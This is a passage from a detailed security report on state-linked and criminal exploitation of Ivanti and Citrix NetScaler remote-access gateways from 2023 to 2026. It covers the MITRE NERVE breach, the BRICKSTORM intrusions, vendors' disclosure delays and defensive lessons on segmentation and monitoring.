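These changes did not prevent the next campaign, which exploited CVE-2025-0282, a flaw affecting release 22.7R2 in the newer product line. That release's operating system included SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do, but the attackers switched it off after breaking in and back on when they had finished.

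Ivanti offered its zero-trust product, which checks the user and device for each application, as one way to leave version 9. But CVE-2024-21893, CVE-2025-0282 and CVE-2025-22457 also affected that product's gateways, although by late February 2024 Mandiant had seen successful exploitation of CVE-2024-21893 only on Connect Secure. A customer who changes the design of its remote access may keep some of the same flaws if the new gateway shares code with the old one.

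### New chains in October 2026

The zero-days that Volexity discovered in October 2026 followed the pattern of January 2024. An authentication bypass and a remote code execution flaw, which share the identifier CVE-2026-104935, got attackers onto the device, and a third flaw then gave them full control. Ivanti released a fix for the first two on 13 October but was still working on the third, Greig reported. CISA gave federal agencies until that Friday to install the update.

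Volexity found no malware that would have let the attacker return without exploiting the gateway again, a clear change from UNC5221's fake upgrades and hidden web shells. An attacker with a working zero-day may not need persistence. If the attacker has left no such malware, a patch that fully closes the flaw shuts them out of the gateway, though any stolen passwords still work.

Ivanti's July release fixed part of the problem for newer versions. Attackers could have used it to work out where to look in older ones, as they probably did with the February 2025 patch. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it.

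Kovacs (2026), in *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*, reported that attackers had combined two further flaws, CVE-2026-111357 and CVE-2026-118527, with CVE-2026-104935. According to Security NEXT's *「Ivanti Connect Secure」の脆弱性悪用で注意喚起* (2026), CVE-2026-111357 lets someone with existing access to the device gain greater privileges, which matches the flaw that Ivanti had left open on 13 October. CVE-2026-118527 lets a logged-in user place files of their choice on the device. CISA added CVE-2026-111357 to its list of exploited flaws on 29 October, withdrew it, and added it again the next day. Customers who use that list to decide what to patch could briefly have thought the entry was a mistake.

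## What happened behind the gateway: MITRE, a US infrastructure operator and the BRICKSTORM intrusions

What attackers can take through a gateway depends on the network behind it. In June 2023, attackers took over a NetScaler appliance at a critical-infrastructure operator and copied directory data but got no further. Around the turn of 2024, attackers entered a research network at MITRE through its Ivanti gateway and within about a week controlled the servers that ran the network. The backdoor they left there, BRICKSTORM, turned up again in a series of longer intrusions in which attackers copied source code and read engineers' email.

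### MITRE's research network

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024), MITRE had gone 15 years without a major security incident. The attackers entered NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE uses for research, development and prototyping.

The attackers used the two Ivanti zero-days that became public in January 2024. Anvilogic's *MITRE Offers Initial Findings of the Cyberattack on Its NERVE Network* (2024) traces the earliest activity to 31 December 2023. Crumpton and Clancy's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024), written for MITRE, explains that the attackers got past MFA by hijacking the sessions of users who had already logged in through the gateway. They then used a compromised administrator account to move through the VMware servers that ran the network's virtual machines.

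A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run dozens of them. Administrators manage VMware's virtual machines from a central console called vCenter, where they can create, copy or delete any of them. An intruder with administrator rights there can do the same without breaking into each machine.

By 5 January the attackers were using administrator credentials to take control of these servers. On 7 January they installed BRICKSTORM and a web shell called BEEFLUSH. Ivanti did not disclose its flaws until 10 January, so MITRE had neither a patch nor a workaround when it lost control of the servers.

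The attackers also created their own virtual machines directly on the physical servers, bypassing vCenter, so the machines did not appear in its inventory or in the servers' web interface. These hidden machines ran BRICKSTORM and connected to both the internet and the administrative part of NERVE, in effect giving the attackers their own gateway into the network. An altered startup script relaunched the machines whenever a server restarted.

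Administrators can find such machines by comparing the registered virtual machines with those actually running, and MITRE published a tool that does this. After consulting VMware's security team, Crumpton and Clancy recommended secure boot as the most effective defence against the altered script. Secure boot checks whether anyone has tampered with a server's startup process.

SecurityWeek reported that the attackers took data out through the BUSHWALK web shell. The amount they took is not public. In April 2024 MITRE was still working out what information was involved, and it didn't disclose this in the statement it issued at the end of its investigation.

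#### What MITRE missed, and what held

MITRE had followed advice from Ivanti and the US government to upgrade, replace and harden its Ivanti system. But it did not detect the attackers' move into the VMware servers, according to its first report, quoted by MSSP Alert. Its technology chief, Charles Clancy, said in a video published with MITRE's statement (2024) that the recommended steps were "clearly not enough".

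The attackers had been in MITRE's VMware servers for at least five days when Ivanti published its first advice, which concerned the gateway. Replacing the gateway would have closed the original way in, but the hidden machines had their own connection to the internet. MITRE found signs of the intrusion only in April, more than three months after it began.

MITRE found no indication that the attackers had reached its core enterprise network or its partners' systems. That finding is weak evidence on its own, because the intruders had gone undetected for three months. SecurityWeek also reported that they tried and failed to move to other resources between mid-February and mid-March, which is better evidence that something blocked them. The most likely barrier is the separation between NERVE and the rest of MITRE.

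Inside NERVE the attackers met less resistance. Clancy afterwards called for micro-segmentation, which divides a network into much smaller zones.

In April MITRE blamed a "foreign nation-state threat actor" without naming a country. In its closing statement, it called the attacker a "Chinese nation-state adversary" but gave no evidence for the change. Crumpton and Clancy wrote more cautiously that the attacker "aligns with" UNC5221, which Mandiant only suspects of links to China. MITRE's judgement deserves weight because MITRE had access to its own systems and help from the security firm CrowdStrike, but it comes from the victim rather than a government.

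### The infrastructure operator that contained the break-in

CVE-2023-3519 let attackers run code remotely, without logging in, on NetScaler devices set up as remote-access gateways or login servers. Citrix released a fix on 18 July 2023. Attackers had already used the flaw in June against a critical-infrastructure organisation, which CISA's *Threat Actors Exploiting Citrix CVE-2023-3519 to Implant Webshells* (2023) describes but does not name.

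The operator did not use the appliance for live services, but it stored an encrypted password for the operator's Active Directory. The key was on the same appliance, so the attackers could decrypt the password. They used it to list the organisation's users, computers and groups, and the other domains its directory trusted. Then they encrypted the results, disguised them as an image file and collected them through the appliance's web server.

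The attackers then tried to find out which other machines they could reach, but failed because the operator had put the appliance in a segmented part of its network. They also tried to log in to a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory, by relaying their traffic through the appliance, but firewall rules and account restrictions stopped them. Only certain internal accounts could log in to the domain controller, and the stolen account was evidently not one of them.

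A gateway must query the directory to check logins, but the operator could limit the gateway's account to little more than that. A test appliance arguably did not need a working password for the directory at all. The stolen list would still help anyone planning a second attack.

The operator also preserved evidence of the intrusion. The attackers had deleted a file that controls logins to the appliance, probably to lock out its administrators. Administrators usually regain access by restarting the device in a special mode, which can erase traces of the attack, but the operator had a separate login key ready and got in without restarting. It identified the compromise itself and reported it to CISA in July, so the intruders had weeks to look for a way around the barriers, compared with months at MITRE.

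#### The second victim

In September 2023 CISA added a second victim to the advisory. The attackers gained full control of that victim's appliance within an hour of planting a web shell. As with the first victim, they copied lists of users, groups and computers from the directory. They then deleted the files they had collected and some of the access, error and login records.

This organisation also detected the intrusion and found no signs of further malicious activity, so the result looks much like the first victim's. But only the first victim could show what had stopped the intruders. For this one, CISA doesn't report any failed attempt to reach a domain controller or describe how the network was divided. The attackers may have met a barrier, wanted only the directory data, or gone further and deleted the records that would have shown it.

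CISA's update also includes reports from other organisations that investigated these attacks. Some attackers captured the passwords administrators typed to log in to the appliance. Others made their web shell return after every restart. Attackers also used a Windows computer to run a Microsoft tool that copies directory data. NetScaler appliances don't run Windows, so the intruders had probably got beyond the appliance in at least one network.

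The two break-ins are useful evidence about segmentation, but they don't show which governments attack gateways, because CISA's account doesn't attribute them to any state or group.

### BRICKSTORM: a year or more without detection

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions in the United States that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. Most of the victims were law firms, technology companies, online software providers, and companies that run outsourced business processes. The attackers stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

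They managed this largely by hiding on appliances without endpoint-monitoring software. Security teams often leave these appliances out of their inventories and central logs. BRICKSTORM runs on Linux and on the related BSD systems that many appliances use. It can also relay traffic, so an attacker can use an infected appliance to open internal websites and file stores as if from inside the office.

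Searching for known copies of the malware was little help, because Mandiant never saw the attackers use the same copy, or the same control address, at two victims. At one organisation, the attackers installed a copy on the vCenter server after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. Investigators who finished before then could have declared the network clean.

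#### How the attackers got in

Mandiant often could not tell how the attackers had first broken in, because after 393 days many victims had already deleted the logs that would have recorded it. The attackers also ran scripts to hide how they had entered, and in several cases they removed BRICKSTORM, which investigators found only in old backups.

In at least one case the attackers had exploited a zero-day. In others, Mandiant found them working from edge devices early in the intrusion but could not prove that they had exploited a flaw in those devices. Yoder and colleagues concluded that the group focuses on edge devices and remote-access systems. That conclusion is reasonable given the incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show that all or most of the intrusions began at a gateway.

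#### From the appliance to the virtualisation servers

In several intrusions, the attackers installed BRICKSTORM on a network appliance and then logged in to vCenter with valid passwords, which malware on the appliance had probably captured. On one vCenter server they added a program that could record the passwords of everyone who logged in through its web page. People who use vCenter tend to have powerful accounts elsewhere too.

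At at least two victims, the attackers used vCenter to copy whole servers, including domain controllers, login servers and password vaults. They never switched the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran, and the attackers could open the copied disk and read its password database. In one example, the attackers copied a domain controller in less than five minutes and deleted the copy within half an hour of starting.

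This technique defeats some of the protection that segmentation gives. A firewall can stop an intruder from logging in to a domain controller over the network, as it did at the infrastructure operator, but an intruder who controls the server on which the domain controller runs can still copy the domain controller's disk.

#### What they took

The attackers sought email at victim after victim. To read it, they used applications registered in Microsoft's cloud login system that had permission to read any mailbox in the organisation. Some of the mailboxes belonged to people whose work related to China's economic or espionage interests. Others belonged to software developers and system administrators, whose messages can reveal how a product or network works and where its weaknesses are.

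In several cases they also logged in to internal code stores with genuine accounts and downloaded entire repositories. Yoder and colleagues thought that technology companies' intellectual property could help the group find new zero-days. If so, material stolen in one intrusion could help the group carry out the next. Yoder and colleagues had high confidence that the group attacked online software providers to reach their customers or the data held for those customers.

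In these cases, source code is the closest match to the files an AI developer would most want to protect. Once the attackers had a working account and a route into the network, they could download it much as an engineer would, without a special exploit.

#### What governments added

On 4 December 2025, the American and Canadian cyber security agencies and the NSA said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using BRICKSTORM. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), updated on 19 December, identifies government services and information technology as the main sectors affected. CISA officials would not say explicitly on a press call whether US federal agencies were among the victims, according to The Record's *CISA, NSA warn of China’s BRICKSTORM malware after incident response efforts*.

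This is firmer than Mandiant's attribution to UNC5221 and "closely related, suspected China-nexus threat clusters". The attackers Mandiant followed copied servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. Those hours fit the attribution but are weak evidence for it, since other countries share the time zone and attackers can choose when they work.

The agencies also described one intrusion that CISA had investigated. It began on a web server in the victim's demilitarised zone (DMZ), the part of a network that holds internet-facing machines and is meant to shield the rest. On 11 April 2024 the attackers used a web shell on that server. CISA doesn't know how or when the web shell got there, so this case cannot be counted as a gateway break-in.

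On the same day, the attackers used a service account to open a remote desktop session on a domain controller in the DMZ and copied its database of accounts. On 12 April they used a second service account to reach a domain controller in the internal network and copied its database too. From this second database they obtained the password of an outside company that managed systems for the victim, which they used to enter vCenter and install BRICKSTORM.

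The attackers also used the web server to reach two jump servers (machines through which administrators connect to sensitive systems) and a server that handled federated login. They stole cryptographic keys from the login server. If these included the key used to sign proofs of identity, the attackers could have forged those proofs and logged in to other services as any user. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later.

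One of the agencies' detection rules searches for the name "ldap-ivanti", which looks like the account an Ivanti gateway would use to query a directory. The agencies don't explain the name, so it is at most a hint that attackers had used such an account in other intrusions.

### Which control made the difference

| Victim | Entry point | How far the attackers got | Main control that worked or failed |
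|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2023 | NetScaler zero-day | Directory data | Segmentation and account limits blocked the domain controller |
| Second NetScaler victim, 2023 | NetScaler appliance | Directory data, as far as the victim could tell | The victim detected the intrusion; CISA reports no barrier |
| MITRE, 2023–24 | Ivanti zero-days | Virtualisation servers; data taken from NERVE | Separation from other networks apparently held; monitoring inside NERVE missed the intruders |
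| BRICKSTORM victim investigated by CISA, 2024–25 | Web server, original entry unknown | Domain controllers, vCenter and login keys | Open routes from the DMZ to the internal network |
| BRICKSTORM victims investigated by Mandiant | Often unknown, with signs of edge devices | Source code, email and, in some cases, password vaults | No monitoring software on the appliances |

Attackers compromised both MITRE's gateway and the infrastructure operator's by exploiting a zero-day in each. The outcomes differed because of what each gateway and its accounts could reach. At the BRICKSTORM victim that CISA investigated, intruders used remote desktop and Windows file sharing to move from the DMZ into the internal network. The agencies now advise organisations to disable both on that route. The infrastructure operator's firewall had blocked an attempt to use Windows file sharing against its domain controller.

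This comparison rests on very few cases, and the operator's appliance was not in live use, which probably made it easier to isolate. A gateway that serves thousands of staff has to let them reach the systems they work on, so segmentation can reduce the number of systems an intruder can reach through it but cannot block access to all of them.

If a test machine and a password vault run on the same virtualisation server, whoever controls that server can read both, however well the network separates them. The vCenter console should therefore be at least as hard to reach as the most sensitive machine it manages. Yoder and colleagues recommended requiring MFA for logins to vCenter's web page and sending its logs to a central system. The MFA requirement would help against stolen passwords, though MITRE's intruders had bypassed MFA by hijacking open sessions.

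CISA's February 2024 advice on Ivanti devices addresses that problem more directly by telling organisations to allow only unprivileged accounts to connect through the gateway. A stolen session would then carry no right to administer servers. The measure is inconvenient because administrators need another way to work remotely, and it would not have stopped an intruder who found an administrator's password elsewhere.

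CISA and Mandiant also advised limiting the internet connections that an appliance can open, which makes it harder for a backdoor like BRICKSTORM to contact the attackers. This limit alone would probably not have stopped the thefts at the infrastructure operator and MITRE. At the infrastructure operator, the attackers downloaded the stolen file from the appliance's web server in reply to their own request. At MITRE, they used a web shell, which also normally sends data back in reply to an incoming request.

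## Citrix NetScaler, 2026: weeks of undetected access and a second flaw in patched devices

Attackers spent at least three weeks breaking into NetScaler devices before Citrix released a fix on 27 September 2026. Mandiant suspects that states sponsored the early intrusions, and it knows of dozens of affected organisations. Within about a week of the fix, attackers were using another zero-day against patched devices.

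Attackers had already used three other NetScaler flaws that year:

| Flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | Earliest reported exploitation | Fix available by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3055 | By 26 March | End of March | Yes |
| CVE-2026-8452 | 30 June | By 17 August | Yes |
| CVE-2026-19490 | 19 August | 3 September | Yes |
| CVE-2026-88771 | 27 September | Before disclosure | No |
| CVE-2026-88772 | 27 September | Early September | No |
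| CVE-2026-88779 | By 5 October | By 5 October | No |

Prompt updating would have protected a customer against the first three flaws, as far as anyone has reported, but not against the zero-days.

### Three flaws around the login page

CVE-2026-3055 resembled Citrix Bleed. An outsider could read session tokens or login details from the device's memory, according to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). Within days, decoy systems recorded attacks that matched watchTowr's published demonstration, as heise's *Attacks ongoing on Citrix Gateway and Netscaler ADC* reported.

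CVE-2026-8452 was one of six flaws that Citrix fixed on 30 June. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NetScaler Products* (2026) lists severity scores of 6.9 to 8.8 for the six, so Citrix rated none of them critical. The US National Vulnerability Database, which uses an older version of the scoring system, scored CVE-2026-8452 at 9.8. The flaw was a buffer overflow in the code that checks SAML messages, the signed statements of identity used in federated login. Citrix said it could crash the device, and watchTowr later showed that it could also let an outsider take control.

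Canada's cyber security agency was the first to report signs of attacks on this flaw, on 17 August, according to Field Effect. That was ten days before the reports of web shells, and it left customers a little under seven weeks to update. By 27 August, CISA was urging government agencies to patch immediately (Kovacs, 2026, *Recent Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*).

On 2 July, NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway products* (2026) had already described multiple Citrix flaws as reportedly under active exploitation. The first known signs of attacks on CVE-2026-8452 date from August, so the alert may have referred to another flaw from the same batch.

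Citrix called the third flaw, CVE-2026-19490, an authentication bypass and scored it 9.3. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation Expected for Critical Authentication Bypass Patched in Citrix NetScaler* explains that it affected devices set up as remote-access gateways or login servers. Triskele Labs (2026) warned that an attacker could use it to reach internal services without valid credentials. On newer software versions, a device was exposed only if the customer had set up SAML login, but on some older versions every gateway was exposed.

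Rapid7 had seen no attacks by 19 August but told customers to treat the update as an emergency, according to Help Net Security's *Citrix urges customers to fix critical NetScaler authentication bypass (CVE-2026-19490)*. Arghire (2026) reported in *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* that attacks had begun by 3 September. CSA Singapore noted in *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* that exploit code was public. Customers therefore had 15 days to update, and many large organisations take longer.

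All three flaws involved federated login in at least some set-ups, as did two of Ivanti's flaws in early 2024. CVE-2026-19490 also affected Citrix's zero-trust product when customers ran it with their own NetScaler devices. Ivanti's zero-trust gateways had similarly shared flaws with Connect Secure.

### The September pair

On 27 September Citrix fixed eight flaws and confirmed that attackers were already using two of them. Either one alone could give an outsider control of the device without a login. Citrix scored both at 9.5 for severity.

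CVE-2026-88771 was a command-injection flaw that affected every NetScaler device in its default configuration. Citrix Bleed, in 2023, did not affect customers who used NetScaler only to balance traffic, but this flaw did.

CVE-2026-88772 was a memory overflow that let an attacker run code or crash the device. It affected only devices with DTLS turned on. DTLS is a form of encryption suited to traffic that cannot tolerate delays, such as a remote desktop. NetScaler turns it on by default for VPN connections (Zorz, 2026, *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks*), so a typical remote-access gateway was open to both flaws.

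Palo Alto Networks counted more than 50,000 exposed NetScaler instances that might be vulnerable to both flaws, according to *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* (Kapko, 2026). That is more than twice the number of internet addresses Shadowserver was tracking a day later. Some of the instances Palo Alto counted may not be vulnerable, so its figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of devices at risk.

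### Three weeks of targeted intrusions

Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group identified the attacks only in late September, according to Google Cloud's *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (2026). They then found that attackers had been exploiting CVE-2026-88772 since at least early September. Australia's cyber security agency told organisations to search their records from at least 4 September.

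The start date may still change. Jones wrote on 30 September that the attacks went back more than a month, which would mean they began in August. His estimate may include attacks through the flaws Citrix had fixed that summer. *Assume compromise* (Whittaker, 2026) also noted that Mandiant's timeline could move earlier as investigators found new cases.

Mandiant's Charles Carmakal said the company knew of dozens of affected organisations in North America and Europe. They included governments, banks and other financial firms, universities and schools, telecommunications companies, and legal and professional firms. Citrix Bleed and BRICKSTORM affected a similar mix of organisations.

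Zorz (2026), in *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)*, reports that the flaw gave the attackers full control of the operating system and that they then planted disguised web shells. In some cases they changed the settings of the device's built-in web server so that it would run files that looked like Linux software packages. In others, they made their commands to the web shell look like requests for images. An administrator who skimmed the files or the traffic would probably have noticed nothing odd.

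The attackers also installed a tunnelling program, which the investigators named SLAPSHOT. It relayed the attackers' traffic through the gateway into the internal network. This traffic is hard to pick out because the gateway connects to internal systems all day in normal use.

Google's account of the flaw is partly inference, because its investigators did not have the attackers' exploit code and worked out the method from records of the attacks. Their evidence for what the attackers did afterwards is better, because they had the web shells and the tunnelling tool.

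On 24 September, an attacker tried a zero-day against one of GreyNoise's decoy gateways and failed to get in, but the attempt still revealed the planned next steps. According to Zorz (2026), in *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)*, these included gaining administrator access, hiding a web shell and removing traces from the logs.

### Who was behind the early attacks

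Carmakal said that "advanced and suspected state-sponsored threat actors" were likely behind the first targeted intrusions through CVE-2026-88772. He did not name a country or group in his statement. Kevin Beaumont, the independent researcher who had followed Citrix Bleed, also thought the attackers were probably aligned with a state, because they seemed well resourced and interested in espionage.

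This attribution is weaker than the one Mandiant made for the Ivanti attacks, which identified a group and a suspected link to China. Carmakal's wording allows for more than one attacker, and it does not cover the early use of CVE-2026-88771. Patience, a valuable zero-day and careful disguise are consistent with an intelligence service, but also with a well-funded criminal group. On 2 October Whittaker wrote that it was still not known who was responsible.

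The number of victims is also uncertain. Beaumont said he was tracking more than a hundred, but this was his own unofficial count, as Lahousse notes in *Lek in Citrix NetScaler en de beveiliging als voordeur*. The Dutch NCSC-NL had confirmed at least two cases of misuse by 28 September, according to Skipr's *Minstens twee keer misbruik gemaakt van problemen bij Citrix* (2026). Finland's cyber security centre reported break-ins there before the fix came out. Citrix did not say how many customers had been affected.

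### A warning that arrived as a rumour

Many customers first heard about the attacks from someone other than Citrix. According to Beaumont, European government sources were warning organisations about them throughout the week before the fix. On the afternoon of Friday 25 September, NCSC-NL sent a confidential warning to companies and other organisations after a tip from a European partner. IT suppliers passed the warning to their customers, and that day a thread about it appeared on Reddit.

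For most of the weekend, security teams had to decide whether to shut down their remote access based on a rumour. Jones (2026) reported in *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* that callers were urging them to disconnect their servers before any authority had publicly confirmed the flaws. Coalition, an insurance company, alerted potentially vulnerable customers without confirmation from Citrix or CISA. Citrix published its advisory on Sunday, nearly two days after the first rumours, and CISA followed with a public alert the same day.

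Ben Harris, the head of watchTowr, told Kapko that Citrix could have confirmed the attacks and given customers basic defensive advice without revealing technical details that would help attackers. "When active exploitation is underway, hours matter," he said. Joe Toomey, an executive at Coalition, called Citrix "unconscionably irresponsible" for its silence.

Citrix did not directly answer Kapko's questions about the delay. It said it had "recently identified" critical flaws and had immediately developed and released new software. It did not say when it learned of the attacks, which matters most for judging its conduct. A fix by Sunday was quick if Citrix found out on Friday, but if it had known since early in the week, customers lost several days in which they could have disconnected.

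Harris's criticism is fair, at least for the weekend. An early announcement can help other attackers, a risk Citrix had weighed before publishing its workaround in December 2019. But by Friday evening Reddit users were already discussing the existence of the new flaw, so silence no longer kept much from attackers. It mainly hurt customers who had no contact at a government agency and no well-informed supplier. The three weeks before that weekend were more harmful to the early victims, and nobody seems to have noticed the attacks then in time to warn them.

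Whittaker linked the flaws to repeated rounds of layoffs, reported by Bloomberg, in which Citrix lost experienced engineers. On 28 September, Kapko counted 26 Citrix entries added since late 2021 to CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited, including five in 2026. The layoffs may have contributed, but old code and the products' value to attackers would also explain a high count.

### Exploit code and mass attacks

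Within about a day of the fix, the attacks changed from stealthy targeting to what Zorz called "spray and pray". WatchTowr published an analysis of CVE-2026-88771 with working exploit code, and within minutes the security firm Lupovis recorded attacks on its decoy systems. These attackers were scanning the whole internet for unpatched devices.

WatchTowr had criticised Citrix for leaving customers unprotected, but the code WatchTowr published then shortened the time those customers had to update. Such code helps defenders test their devices and write detection rules. Skilled attackers could have worked out the flaw from the fix, as Mandiant believes UNC5221 did with an Ivanti update in 2025. But the speed of the attacks suggests that many attackers were waiting for someone else to do that work, and a delay of even a few days would have helped customers who could not arrange an update before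 Monday.

The two phases put different organisations at risk. A law firm or ministry that interested the early attackers could have been breached in the first week of September even with every update installed. An organisation of no interest to spies was mainly at risk from 28 September, and only if it had neither updated its device nor disconnected it. Criminals can do serious damage quickly once inside. In one attack through CitrixBleed 2, the security firm Huntress saw intruders deploy ransomware within an hour, according to Lahousse.

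CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the European Union's institutions, warned that web shells could remain after the update. The Dutch central government's chief information officer told all government bodies to assume an attacker might already have access and to look for traces. Citrix supplied a detection script but acknowledged that it might miss compromises because attackers change their methods.

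CISA and Belgium's cyber security centre asked organisations to preserve evidence before updating, and NCSC-NL specified logs and a copy of the device's memory. This advice conflicted with the need to update within hours, unless an organisation had already disconnected its gateway. Organisations that had kept theirs running had to either leave the device exposed while they copied the evidence or update at once and risk losing it.

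### Switching off, and what it cost

Z-CERT, which helps the Dutch healthcare sector with digital security, advised hospitals to temporarily switch off their NetScaler systems or monitor them more closely. Omroep Brabant's *Storing bij ziekenhuizen komt door 'kritieke kwetsbaarheden' in systeem* (2026) reported that patients of the Amphia hospital in Breda and the Elisabeth-TweeSteden hospital in Tilburg had been unable to see their records online since Sunday morning. The Tilburg hospital said it had taken preventive measures after signals from an outside party.

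Darroch (2026) reports in *Hospitals block access to patients' records after cyber threat* that doctors at the affected hospitals could still open the records, but patients could not see them during online consultations. The Frisius medical centre in Leeuwarden restored access on Sunday, while Amphia's patients had to wait until Monday evening. Both hospitals stressed that they had not been hacked, and Amphia said care had continued as normal.

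The Dutch central government also disconnected its Citrix systems from the internet. As a result, some interior ministry staff could not log in from home that weekend, Darroch reported.

The shutdown caused only modest disruption, partly because it fell on a weekend and a fix arrived on Sunday. After the Dutch advice of January 2020, most ministries needed about two weeks to get all their systems running again. A break-in can be far more disruptive than a precaution. In 2025, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service restricted access for two months after attackers exploited a Citrix flaw to get into its systems.

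Disconnecting the gateway on 26 or 27 September was too late to keep out the early attackers, but it cut off any who were working through it and protected the device from the mass attacks that began soon afterwards. Monitoring was the weaker option that weekend because few customers knew what traces to look for until Citrix and security firms published them.

Some owners elsewhere seem to have taken the same precaution. Shadowserver counted more than 23,000 NetScaler devices online on 28 September and about 21,000 on 1 October. The drop is consistent with reports of organisations taking devices out of service, though such counts also vary from day to day.

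### Fixed on Sunday, exposed again within days

Customers who had updated promptly were soon at risk again. By 5 October, Citrix had confirmed that attackers were exploiting another zero-day, CVE-2026-88779, against fully patched devices, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier*.

The second flaw's CVE number directly follows those of the eight flaws in the September advisory. Vendors often reserve CVE numbers in blocks, so this does not show that Citrix already knew about the flaw. Attackers may have known about it and held it back, or found it while examining the September fix. Either way, an organisation that had checked its gateway for intruders at the end of September had to check again.

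On 12 October, CISA urged customers to patch again after another critical flaw was discovered, according to *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* (Jones, 2026). Staff still investigating the September attacks had to handle this update too. Emergency gateway updates can interrupt remote access, so they need planning even when the software is ready.

The largest batch came in November. *Citrix Patches 12 NetScaler and Secure Access Client Flaws, Including Authentication Bypass* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists nine critical flaws in the NetScaler devices themselves and a tenth in NetScaler Console, Citrix's management software, that let an outsider get past the login. *Citrix Patches 10 Critical NetScaler Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) also gives the number of critical flaws as ten. The other two flaws were less severe and affected the program that staff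 install on their own computers.

One of the nine, CVE-2026-120868, affected every NetScaler device, whatever its settings. The most severe, CVE-2026-107412, scored 9.5 and affected remote-access gateways and login servers. Others were in optional features, including one that emails a login code to the user and one that checks the user's computer before letting it connect. Customers turn on both features to make logins safer, but each adds code that an attacker can reach.

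Citrix said the November fixes followed a deeper, AI-assisted review of its code. Finding flaws this way gives customers a chance to update before attackers learn of them, a chance they did not have in September. The batch fixed ten critical flaws, which suggests that many had gone unnoticed in the software. Attackers can also study each fix to learn about the flaw it corrects.

Citrix described all nine device flaws as memory errors that could cause unpredictable behaviour or denial of service. It had described CVE-2026-8452 in similar terms in June, seven weeks before the first signs of exploitation. Customers who remembered that flaw had good reason to install the November update at once.

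## What the campaigns have in common and where they differ

In nine of the ten campaigns below, attackers exploited at least one flaw for between a week and two months before the vendor fixed it.

| Campaign | Type of flaw | Known exploitation before a fix | MFA defeated? | Access outlasted the fix? | Attribution and its strength | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrix, 2019–20 | Path traversal leading to remote code execution | 7 to 12 days, depending on version | No login needed | Yes, through backdoors | APT29: near certain (governments). APT41: stated without reservation by one company | None confirmed publicly |
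| Pulse Secure, 2019–20 | File reading without login | None known | Not reported | Yes, through stolen passwords | APT29: near certain (governments). An "Iran-based" attacker | Passwords |
| Pulse Secure, 2020–21 | Remote code execution, plus older flaws | At least 13 days | Yes, by altered login code | Yes, through altered updates and stolen passwords | Suspected Chinese groups (Mandiant) | Passwords, emails, intellectual property |
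| Citrix, summer 2023 | Remote code execution | At least 18 days | No login needed | Yes, through web shells | None | Directory data |
| Citrix Bleed, 2023 | Memory leak | About six weeks | Yes, by stolen tokens | Yes, through open sessions | LockBit: firm for Boeing. UNC5221: suspected (Google) | Boeing data; data on 36 million Xfinity customers |
| Ivanti, 2023–24 | Authentication bypass and command injection | 59 days to the first patches | Yes, by hijacked sessions at MITRE | Yes, through hidden machines at MITRE | UNC5221: suspected Chinese group (Mandiant) | Passwords; MITRE research-network data |
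| Ivanti, 2024–25 | Two buffer overflows | About three weeks for one, none known for the other | Possibly, by copied session data | Yes, through faked upgrades | UNC5221: suspected Chinese group (Mandiant) | Passwords, possibly keys |
| Citrix, 2025 | Memory leak and memory overflows | About seven weeks for CVE-2025-6543 | Yes, by stolen tokens | Yes, through open sessions | No state named | Not public |
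| Citrix, September 2026 | Command injection and memory overflow | At least three weeks | No login needed | Possibly, through web shells | Suspected state-sponsored, no country named | Not public |
| Ivanti, October 2026 | Authentication bypass and remote code execution, plus a flaw giving full control | 10 days to the first fix | No login needed | Only through stolen passwords | Unidentified; possibly criminal (low confidence) | Domain credentials, device configuration |

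The exploitation periods may lengthen as investigators find earlier cases. The table omits the BRICKSTORM intrusions because Mandiant often could not tell how they began.

### Quiet use, then mass use

Once a vendor discloses a zero-day, attackers lose their main reason for using it sparingly. The Citrix Bleed attacks, the Ivanti attacks of early 2024 and the NetScaler attacks of September 2026 all grew into mass exploitation within about two weeks of the vendor's announcement.

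*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), concludes that Chinese-linked espionage groups are probably getting better at sharing exploits, which may be one reason for the speed. It infers this from timing, because a growing number of separate clusters were exploiting flaws close to disclosure. However, groups working independently from the same published fix would produce much the same pattern.

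The same sequence occurred with other business software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on the firm's investigations, describes a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software that at least four clusters probably exploited before the April 2025 fix and six more exploited afterwards. It also estimates that attackers first exploited flaws an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018, but seven days before it in 2025. The 2025 average does not show that most of these flaws were exploited before a fix, because a few that attackers used for months beforehand can lower it substantially.

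There are exceptions. Attackers seem to have started exploiting Pulse Secure's 2019 flaw only after researchers had presented it. Amazon saw someone use CitrixBleed 2 indiscriminately while it was still a zero-day, so even organisations of no interest to spies may be attacked before a flaw is announced.

### Fixes that left the intruder inside

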